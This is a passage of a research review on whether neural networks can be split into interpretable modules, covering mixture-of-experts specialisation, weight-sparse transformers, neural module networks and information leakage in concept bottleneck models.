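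The table gives results for 100 classes of photographs. The "information" column shows how much knowing which module is strongest reveals about an image's class, from 0 to 1.39 for four modules. For the last two columns, the researchers matched each class to its dominant module, then switched off one module at a time. The first number in each pair is the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the switched-off module's own classes, and the second is the loss on the rest.

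| Training | Accuracy | Information | Second layer: own / other | Third layer: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 32.2 / 21.6 | 19.9 / 13.1 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 | 37.4 / 15.5 | 24.5 / 10.6 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 22.4 / 11.4 | 27.3 / 9.2 |

In Rossigneux and Haroun's own results, the clusterability penalty lowered accuracy by about one point, the same as competition, although they write that the penalty damages accuracy. On a second set of photographs, neither method reduced accuracy. The information scores support their case better. Under competition, related classes shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance, and some modules responded mainly to dogs or to vehicles.

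The effects of switching modules off are less clear. In the second layer, the gap between the effect on a module's own classes and on other classes was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 with ordinary training, so the more informative modules were hardly more selective. In the third layer, competition did improve selectivity, with a gap of 18.2 points compared with 6.8. The clusterability penalty produced the largest gap in the second layer, but a few modules dominated most of the classes there.

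Competition trains modules to work alone. When Rossigneux and Haroun applied it to two layers, the network got 59.4% of the images right with only the winning modules on, and 36.2% with every module on. If only the strongest module could act in an agent with several needs, the agent might lose compromises such as the simulated animal's move up, unless one module learned to handle both hunger and thirst and so could no longer be labelled with a single drive.

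### A smaller model can look modular

In both of these studies, groups in an ordinary network sometimes looked as specialised as the trained modules. The size of the parts can also mislead. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study the language model Mistral-7B's activations on 200 prompts from four subject areas. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to describe a list of activations using a few active features. One autoencoder, with 1,024 features, covered all the prompts. Four smaller ones, with 256 features each, covered one subject area apiece.

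Luthra used entropy to measure how much each subject area relied on a few features, with lower entropy meaning more concentration. The large autoencoder scored 3.23, compared with 3.52 when the area labels were shuffled, so the features followed the subject areas to some extent. But a single autoencoder with 256 features and no modules scored 2.70. Reducing the number of features lowered entropy more than using the real labels did, and someone comparing large and small autoencoders could easily have attributed this effect to modularity.

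The main result in favour of modules was that prompts from the same area shared more features, with an overlap of 71.1% for the four autoencoders and 55.7% for the large one. Luthra says this gain holds at matched capacity, but did not measure overlap for the small single autoencoder. Some increase would be likely by chance, because two random sets of 25 features overlap by about 1% when drawn from 1,024 and about 5% when drawn from 256. Luthra also trained each of the four autoencoders on only 50 prompts and tested it on the same prompts. We therefore don't know how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

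### Noise that grows with activity

Adding noise during training can split a network into modules without setting their boundaries in advance. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. They added noise to the neurons' activations during training. The network split into four channels, each running from one input to the matching output, when the noise grew with a neuron's activation, but it formed no modules when the noise had a fixed size.

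A network that mixes its inputs has to cancel the irrelevant ones before they reach an output, and noise makes the cancellation inexact. Fixed noise does not discourage mixing because, at least in a network with one hidden layer, it has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum stays the same when someone rotates the axes of a layer, so mixed signals cost no more than separate ones. Noise that grows with activity corresponds instead to a penalty that multiplies weights by activations:

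$$L_{WA} = \sum_{\text{connections}} W^2 h^2$$

Here $h$ is a neuron's activation and $W$ is the weight of a connection leaving it. This penalty produced the four channels even without noise, but it worked less well with activation functions that level off for large inputs. Dropout is also a form of noise that grows with activity, because switching off a very active neuron changes more than switching off a less active one. This may help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' digit networks more clustered.

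The evidence that these parts have distinct functions is unusually direct, because a channel that receives no connection from $x_2$ cannot compute anything about $x_2$. Qian and colleagues also tried a task that mixed two of the four results at the end. The network kept four channels through its first three layers of weights and mixed the two results only in the last. This resembles an animal that calculates a value for each need and then adds them up, which gives some reason to hope that drives could separate without separate rewards.

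The animal's needs would be harder to separate, however, because they share information such as its position. The method also needs a lot of data, with the number of examples growing roughly as $D m^D$, where $D$ is the number of separate functions and $m$ is the number of examples one function would need alone. If $m$ were 10, four functions would need about 40,000 examples and eight about 800 million. Stronger noise made the network more modular but also less accurate.

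### Fewer weights, and what they do

Training can also discourage mixing by penalising every connection, whatever its length. An L1 penalty adds the absolute size of each weight to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds its square. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to zero lowers the penalty by 0.1 under L1 but only 0.01 under L2, so L1 removes many small weights that L2 would only shrink.

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to calculate $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from two seven-digit binary numbers. To find the weights that mattered to each calculation, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each output changed. Subnetworks that kept only the most important weights for one calculation preserved much of the accuracy on that calculation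 and did worse on the others.

A strong L1 penalty made the subnetworks smaller and more specialised. In the deepest hidden layer, a score for how concentrated each weight's influence was on particular rules rose from 0.28 to 0.88, while the first layer remained largely shared. L2 produced larger and less specialised subnetworks.

Shi and colleagues then fed the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork to calculate $a(a+b)$, without any retraining. With a strong enough L1 penalty, the combination matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule. Showing that a subnetwork still adds in a new arrangement is stronger evidence that its function is addition than showing that its removal causes errors in addition.

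There are two reasons for caution. The accuracies are relative to the full network's, so they do not show how the penalty affected the full network's accuracy. Each rule also had its own outputs, unlike the animal's needs, which makes it easier for the last layers to specialise.

Liu et al. and Qian et al. also trained small networks with only an L1 penalty and got sparse wiring without clear modules. These results are compatible with those of Shi et al., who looked for weights with selective effects, because such weights can exist in a network whose wiring diagram shows no separate groups.

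### Circuits small enough to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took sparsity much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left.

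They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when the activations of all other parts were fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

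The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would dilute this average and cause the complete model to close such lists incorrectly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers therefore understood the circuit well enough to foresee a mistake, as the fourth premise requires.

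These circuits are not modules, though. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some neurons still serve several purposes, especially in harder tasks. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had chosen those three because they seemed simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

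Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that a change to a readable part of the sparse model could be translated into a change in the ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the linked ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The method could therefore be useful for models too large to train sparsely, but the researchers call these results preliminary.

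### When a pressure changes the function

The clusterability penalty mostly rearranges connections, because a network can satisfy it without changing which calculations share a group. A penalty on connection length or on weights can separate calculations if the task consists of independent parts, since the wiring with the lowest penalty then leaves out connections between those parts. Without such parts, the same penalty can produce the three branches that work jointly on one sum. The evidence for separating functions is strongest for activity-dependent noise, but it comes only from small tasks that divide cleanly. Competition changes which inputs each module learns from, so the modules come to handle different kinds of situation, which need not correspond to different motives.

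None of these studies tested whether training can separate an agent's needs. If a designer can already list the needs, giving each one its own reward is a simpler way to assign the work, and the designer doesn't have to search the network for the part that should handle, for example, water.

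## Experts as units of explanation in language models

The networks in the last section were mostly small, but many of the largest language models also consist of separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. Designers adopted this structure to reduce computation, not to make models easier to understand, and in standard training nobody assigns an expert a function in advance. Researchers can therefore use these models to test whether parts that specialize during training end up with functions that a person can name.

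### How a router picks experts

A token reaches the layer as a list of activations, $h$. A small network called the router multiplies this list by its weights to give every expert a score. The experts with the highest scores run, and the rest stay idle. In a common version, the router then turns the selected scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds up the experts' weighted outputs:

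$$g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{r_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i E_i(h)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of expert $i$, $T$ the set of selected experts, $g_i$ an expert's weight and $E_i(h)$ its output. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer runs the two with the highest scores. The weights of those two are 0.73 and 0.27. If they output 10 and 20 at some position in the list, the layer's output there is 7.3 + 5.4 = 12.7. The model adds the layer's output to the token's activations and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

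Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer. The larger Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses 25 billion for each token.

A router resembles the arbitration step in the four-module animal, but it selects experts before any of them has run, so there is no table of what each expert would have output.

Training often includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts, because otherwise a few might process nearly all the inputs, as some modules did in Mittal and colleagues' small networks. The penalty keeps the experts in use but doesn't give them distinct functions.

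### Cleaner neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared neurons in experts with neurons in dense models, which run all their neurons for every token. They used 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they found the neuron whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a probe on that neuron alone. They also trained probes on sets of up to 64 neurons.

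They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of true examples found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Single neurons in experts often scored close to 1 on the probes, while those in dense models scored much lower. The gap shrank as the probes used more neurons, which suggests that dense models spread a concept over many neurons. Experts also scored higher in models that ran a smaller share of their experts at a time. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage, because OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion.

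How the probes were selected may explain part of this result. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained a probe in every layer of a dense model and in every expert of a mixture-of-experts model, then reported the best one from each model. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives 1,024 probes per concept, while a dense model with 16 layers would have 16. If the researchers chose the best probe using the same test scores they reported, luck would raise the best score more in OLMoE than in the dense model.

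The probes for each expert also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. With eight of 64 experts running, an average expert receives 625 of the 5,000 tokens collected for a concept. That leaves about 156 for testing, and scores from small tests vary more by chance. The router may also have already separated many examples of the concept from other tokens. If nine-tenths of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" scores 0.95.

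All these advantages grow when a model has more experts and runs a smaller share of them, so they could also contribute to the trend seen with sparser routing. Repeating the whole search with shuffled concept labels, the usual safeguard for probes, would measure the effect of these advantages.

### Less superposition in toy models

A study of much simpler networks gives another reason to expect cleaner experts, and it avoids this selection problem. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of numbers, each of which stood for a feature and was usually zero. One dense network had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Other networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

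Networks with more experts relied less on superposition, the storing of features as overlapping directions. Features that go to different experts cannot interfere with one another. However, the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity because superposition let it store more features, though this advantage shrank as the number of experts grew.

Chaudhari and colleagues also show that, in principle, a router could avoid superposition entirely by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and five active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts. With a realistic number, many experts still have features in superposition. In a larger test with ordinary starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature without superposition. The features in these experiments were independent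 of one another, unlike those in real text.

### A sentence for each expert

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe whole experts. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest and asked a language model to summarise the expert's role in one sentence. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another completes chemical names. A second language model then used each description to sort 20 new passages by whether the expert was active, as it was in half of them. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 F1.

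That score is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "active" every time would score 0.67 on this test. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) applied the same labelling method but tested the labels on 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it didn't. The labels averaged 0.38 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always answering "active".

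Some of the drop is arithmetic, because the second test has more chances for false alarms. A label that correctly sorts 80% of the passages of each kind scores 0.8 on the balanced test but only 0.55 on the other. The rest of the drop probably comes from the choice of passages and a stricter scorer. Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on passages where the expert's output was especially strong, while Lasy and colleagues included any passage in which the expert ran. A label can therefore describe an expert's strongest responses well but miss most of its ordinary ones.

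Lasy and colleagues found that this ordinary work is varied. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run, then grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for random features, so they were loosely related. One expert responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices. When Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions that covered many features separately, the scores rose to 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE.

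Herbst and colleagues also ran what they call a causal test on 30 experts. A language model, given only each expert's label, wrote sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word's score. This test measures attribution, or how much the expert's output adds to the score. It does not show that the model would choose another word without the expert, since other experts and later layers might compensate. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablations.

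### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects, in particular tokens or in small tasks. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that any specialisation comes from how the model represents text, which is poorly understood, rather than from the experts themselves. The router is linear, so it sends tokens with similar activations to similar experts. They also found that unrelated texts could activate nearly the same experts in deeper layers.

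Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked instead at the neurons within experts. They gave six models texts on mathematics, medicine and code, along with chat and Chinese texts, and measured each neuron's importance to each domain:

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t a_t)^2}$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p_t$ is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron scores high if it contributes strongly, often or both.

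In each layer, the researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons for a domain. When they repeated this with different texts from the same domain, 58–74% of the selected neurons were the same. Between domains, the overlap was 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Most of the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained when the researchers counted only tokens that occurred in every set of texts, so it doesn't come only from the words each domain uses.

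Experts were less neatly divided by domain. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, neurons selected for only one domain were concentrated in about 16% of the experts on average. The router sent those experts 40% of that domain's traffic and 14% of the traffic from other domains, so their specialization was only partial.

Clean neurons and mixed experts can therefore exist in the same model. An expert in this model has 768 neurons. If 40 of them respond only to medical terms and another 40 only to punctuation in code, each of those neurons has a short description, but describing the expert takes a list. Lasy and colleagues argue that it is useful for a router to send unrelated subjects to the same expert, because medical terms and code, for example, rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. The penalty for uneven use may also contribute. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to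 spread each of them over many experts to avoid the penalty.

Some mixed experts might still perform a single task. An expert that closes brackets would be useful in both mathematics and code, so Zhou and colleagues could find it active in two domains and Herbst and colleagues could still describe its task correctly. The expert for C++ and spices is a more serious problem for one-sentence labels, because no obvious task connects the two.

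Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models need the neurons selected for each domain. When they removed the top 10% for code, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any test. This shows that the selected neurons are necessary, but the researchers tested each ablated model only on tasks from the matching domain. In the smaller 6.25% sets, most of the neurons selected for one domain were also selected for another, so the models without their code neurons might have failed at mathematics too.

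An expert's label can help someone decide where to start looking. Switching off that expert would be a crude way to remove what the label describes, because it would also disable neurons the label doesn't describe and leave neurons for the same domain active in other experts.

### Switching experts off

Several studies in 2026 changed experts directly. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes experts that a router prefers for one domain from experts whose routing scores most affect the model's output. In DeepSeek-MoE, reducing the preferred experts' scores lowered accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from 60.8% to 55.6%, while reducing the influential experts' scores lowered it to 51.5%. How often an expert runs is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it affects the output.

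In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) also checked whether switching off experts damaged other domains. They used routing in Command A+ to choose six groups of 16 experts and, before switching any off, recorded what each group should do. A group counted as a module if switching it off damaged its own domain more than switching off random groups did, and damaged every other domain at most a third as much. The table shows how much worse the model's predictions became, in nats, a unit based on the logarithm of a probability.

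| Group chosen for | Increase in own domain | Upper range for random groups | Largest increase elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not given |

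The Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from about 8 to about 49. The Spanish and mathematics groups passed on these averages but failed once the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. The mathematics group also looked less separate on actual problems. Removing it lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, though these tests were small.

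This may underestimate how modular the model is. Salomone and colleagues appear to have switched off the experts with the same 16 numbers in all 32 layers. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next, so a group chosen this way could combine experts for mathematics with unrelated ones. Choosing experts separately in each layer might produce more selective groups. Training can also encourage such groups. *EMO* (2026) describes a method that makes all tokens in a document share one pool of experts, so that parts of the model can work alone.

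Removing a single expert can also have a visible effect. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), researchers gave a model with a specially designed router the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Switching off one expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. The researchers chose that expert because it had the largest weight on this prompt, so the result shows that it mattered there. Testing the expert's label would require predicting the effect of switching it off on new prompts.

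### Routes through several layers

A sequence of experts might have a clearer meaning than any single expert. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested this in Qwen3-30B-A3B by raising the scores of chosen experts across many layers. They recorded which experts usually process the colon in a time such as 10:30, then sent a colon in computer code along the same route. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters the model wrote, but made up only 2% when the route was random.

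Routes for subjects had much less effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a route from Chinese words about religion and used it on neutral English prompts. English religious words became seven times as likely as with a random route, but their probability was still below 1%. Money was the only other subject whose route had a strong effect on probabilities, but the model wrote no more words about money than with a random route. Six of the nine subjects had no reliable effect even on probabilities, and the route for nature made religious words more likely and nature words less likely.

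These interventions also gave the chosen experts about 96% of the weight in their layers, while a typical top expert gets 42%. At roughly the normal weight, the route for religion still more than tripled the probability of religious words, so not all of its effect came from the exaggerated weight.

Routes are also harder to label than experts. This model has about $10^{101}$ possible routes, even counting only the top expert in each layer, so a person would have to know which ones to look for.

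A subject or a format is still very different from a motive. Refusing unsafe requests is more like one, and Lasy and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused. They point out that such results show that experts contribute to a behaviour, but not that this is all the experts do.

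## Whether labelled modules do what their labels say

Researchers had to find labels for experts after training, but a designer can also choose the labels first, build one module for each, and connect the modules so that their names describe a procedure. People can then directly test the second premise, that each part does what its label describes, by writing down what each module should output and comparing that with its actual output.

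### All the dogs are black

A neural module network translates a sentence or question into a small program and runs a trained module for each step. For a pair of photographs and the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

To check a sentence such as "all the dogs are black" against a set of photographs, the "find" module should mark every dog, "filter" should keep only the black ones, "count" should count each set, and "equal" should compare the two counts. If the photographs show two black dogs and a brown one, the counts are 3 and 2, so the sentence is false.

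In the basic version, training scores only the final "true" or "false", so nothing requires the modules to carry out the steps in their names, even though the program reads like a complete explanation of the answer. Subramanian and colleagues checked whether the modules do carry out those steps. In their network, an object detector proposes boxes around things in the photographs, and modules such as "find" and "filter" give each box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have chosen. A box counted as a correct choice if the module gave it a probability above 50% and it overlapped well enough with one the experts had drawn. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so none of the errors could come from mistranslating the sentence.

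The basic network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a similar network without modules (71.7%). But its modules scored only 0.11 F1 against the experts' boxes. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box. In one example, the network correctly answered "false" to the sentence about the dogs although "find" had missed one of them.

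### When a later module takes over earlier steps

Subramanian and colleagues explain that "find" was also doing the job of "filter". If "find" marks only the two black dogs, "filter" has nothing to remove, both counts should be 2, and the network should wrongly answer "true". Training would normally correct this mistake, but the basic network has a flexible counting module that can compensate for it, because it receives the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities. The network has already processed the boxes together with each other and the sentence, so the features of a black dog may contain information about the brown one. The counter can learn to give the right number from these features, and training then does little to correct "find".

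The researchers tried two simpler counters. The first adds up the probabilities, so it can get the right count only if the earlier modules mark the right boxes. However, it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. The second has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to ignore overlapping boxes and low probabilities. Like the first, it receives no visual features.

A second problem was that "find" received too much information about the sentence. Language networks usually represent a word in its context, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may also contain "red". A "find" module that receives only the representation of "car" can therefore learn to find red cars, which leaves "filter" with nothing to do. In one test, the module was supposed to find llamas but marked none, presumably because the sentence also mentioned eating and no llama in the photographs was eating.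 When the researchers blanked out the other words before the network processed the sentence, the module found the llamas.

They also pretrained "find" and "filter" on simpler questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which another dataset supplied the correct boxes.

| Version of the network | Correct answers | Match with experts' boxes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
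| Counter that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter that ignores overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best version was 2.5 points less accurate, but its modules matched their labels four times as well, or about half as well as the detector allowed. Not every module improved. The score for "find" rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while the score for "relocate", which pretraining did not cover, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. In the best version, "find" scored 0.71 on average for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, so the same label can be fairly accurate for common objects and almost worthless for rare ones.

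These scores measure label accuracy, not whether the counter relies on the boxes. One could test this by replacing the output of "find" with the experts' boxes and checking whether the count changes to match. With the flexible counter, correct boxes might even make the answer worse, because the counter learned to work with incorrect ones.

### Questions about text

Subramanian and colleagues found the same problem in a network that answers questions about a written passage. To find the longest touchdown in a report on a football game, "find" should select every touchdown and a sorting module should then pick the longest. The modules spread probability over the words of the passage, and the researchers measured their errors with

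$$\text{error} = -\sum_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a module gives to the $i$-th phrase it should select. If there are two touchdowns and the module gives each 50%, the error is 1.39. If it gives one of them 50% and the other 1%, the error is 5.3.

The average error was 11.2 when the researchers trained only on programs and final answers. It fell to 6.5 when they also trained the modules that find numbers and dates on automatically generated targets. The error of the "find" module fell from 13.7 to 7.6, even though that module had no targets of its own. In this case, making the labels more accurate did not lower the answer score, which went from 65.3 to 65.7.

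Without the sorting and comparison modules, the "find" module has to select only the longest touchdown itself. The researchers report that the error then worsened to 8.4, presumably from 6.5. They also tested a module that could answer any question directly from the passage. Whenever the network chose it, the more readable modules went untrained. In networks trained without programs, removing this module lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9, but it also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

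The evidence is mixed on whether modules that do their named jobs cope better with new combinations of those jobs. With photographs, the researchers tested networks on longer programs than those in training, on programs with more filters, and on new pairings of modules. The versions with more accurate modules did no better, and the least accurate version tended to do best. With text, they trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested them on questions about minimums and "less than". Adding direct training of the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. However, the training targets also gave the network extra information about where the numbers and dates are, which it would need for minimums too. The gain may therefore come from this information rather than from accurate labels.

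### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models use named parts in a simpler arrangement. They first predict concepts that people understand, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized", and then predict the answer, such as a species of bird, from those concepts. Unlike the basic module networks, they learn from correct labels for every concept. This makes the concepts accurate, but they can still carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

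For example, suppose the simulated animal should go to an oasis, which has both food and water, if it is hungry or thirsty. A network predicts a score between 0 and 1 for each of these two concepts, and a later part decides whether to go. The scores for "hungry" might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Hungry? | Thirsty? | Should it go? | Score for "hungry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
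| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

If we count any "hungry" score above 0.5 as "yes", the label is right every time. But the later part of the agent can also get every decision right by sending the animal to the oasis whenever the "hungry" score is above 0.25, without using the "thirsty" score. If a person then sees that the animal is thirsty but not hungry and changes the "hungry" score from 0.4 to 0, the correction is accurate, but it makes the animal stay where it is and go without water.

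Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained networks on a task with this either-or structure. When they gave concept accuracy little weight in training, the scores for the first concept came to resemble the final answer more than the concept. They measure this kind of leakage with

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

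Here $\hat c$ is the predicted score, $c$ is the concept's true value and $y$ is the answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the four cases in the table are equally likely, knowing whether the animal is really hungry removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether it should go. Knowing the leaky score removes all of it, so the leakage is $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$.

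Parisini and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that looked equally good on ordinary measures. In one pair, both networks predicted every concept and every answer correctly, so checking their predicted concepts against the true ones could not distinguish them. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one network was unaffected, but the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below what its final part could have achieved if trained on true concepts.

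This could be dangerous in medicine. The researchers imagine a system that recommends cancer treatment based on biopsies and must first report concepts such as the tumour's grade. If the treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers this, the system may encode that information in its score for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase the information about spread.

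Leakage increased when the list of concepts was incomplete (in 14 of 15 comparisons), when training put little weight on the concepts, and when the final part was too simple for the task (in 7 of 9 comparisons). The counting modules showed that a later module can take over the earlier steps if it is too powerful. These results show that if it is too weak, the earlier steps end up doing some of its work. A designer who keeps the last step simple so that people can follow it may therefore make the earlier labels less accurate.

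### Closing the leak

A simple remedy is to train the concepts separately from the final part and pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. A 0.4 for "hungry" then becomes 0, which removes the extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) propose another remedy in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They predict each concept's activations from its true value alone and penalise the mismatch during training, so the penalty disappears only if the activations contain no other information.

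They tested this by leaving relevant facts off the list of concepts. In one task, the network had to name an object's shape, and the list left out the object's horizontal position. In another, it had to name a bird's species with only some of the usual attributes. The leakage columns show what share of the uncertainty about the missing facts was removed by the activations, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

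| Training | Shape: leakage | Shape: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

In the shape task, the ordinary bottleneck predicted every concept and almost every answer correctly. When the penalty removed the unlabelled information, accuracy fell to 25%, so the named concepts had accounted for very little of the original success. For this reason, Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop should not count against the method. The results were more encouraging in the bird task, where a medium penalty reduced leakage by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy, though no version eliminated it.

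Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a network without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He proposes allowing leakage as long as each concept can still be changed separately. Training therefore inserts the true concepts and requires the network to answer correctly with them in place. In his example, a network that identified birds from 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled activations reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a network restricted to the concepts. The two networks predicted the concepts about equally well. Inserting true concepts improved the first network's answers further. For each species, the five inputs it weighted most were nearly the same as the restricted network's.

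This is good evidence that the network uses its named concepts. But much of the 26-point difference must come from activations with no names, so someone who reads the 22 concepts often can't tell why the network chose one species over another. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but argues that a partial explanation is still useful. Parisini and colleagues conclude instead that a concept-based approach does not suit a task if the concepts are insufficient and no more are available. They also found that some networks exposed to true concepts during training learned to put extra information about the answer into the activations that a correct concept selects. A network can therefore respond well to corrections partly because of this leakage.

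### Testing for leakage

Several other tests compare predicted concepts with true ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts that should be least useful for predicting the answer. It trains one simple classifier on their predicted values and another on their true values, then adds more concepts step by step. If the classifier trained on predicted values gives better answers, those values must contain information that the true values don't.

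*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also tests models with shuffled concepts. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten image classes. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage on this test or when the researchers inserted the true concepts. An existing design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly, because its final part predicted the class from the exact values of the concept scores.

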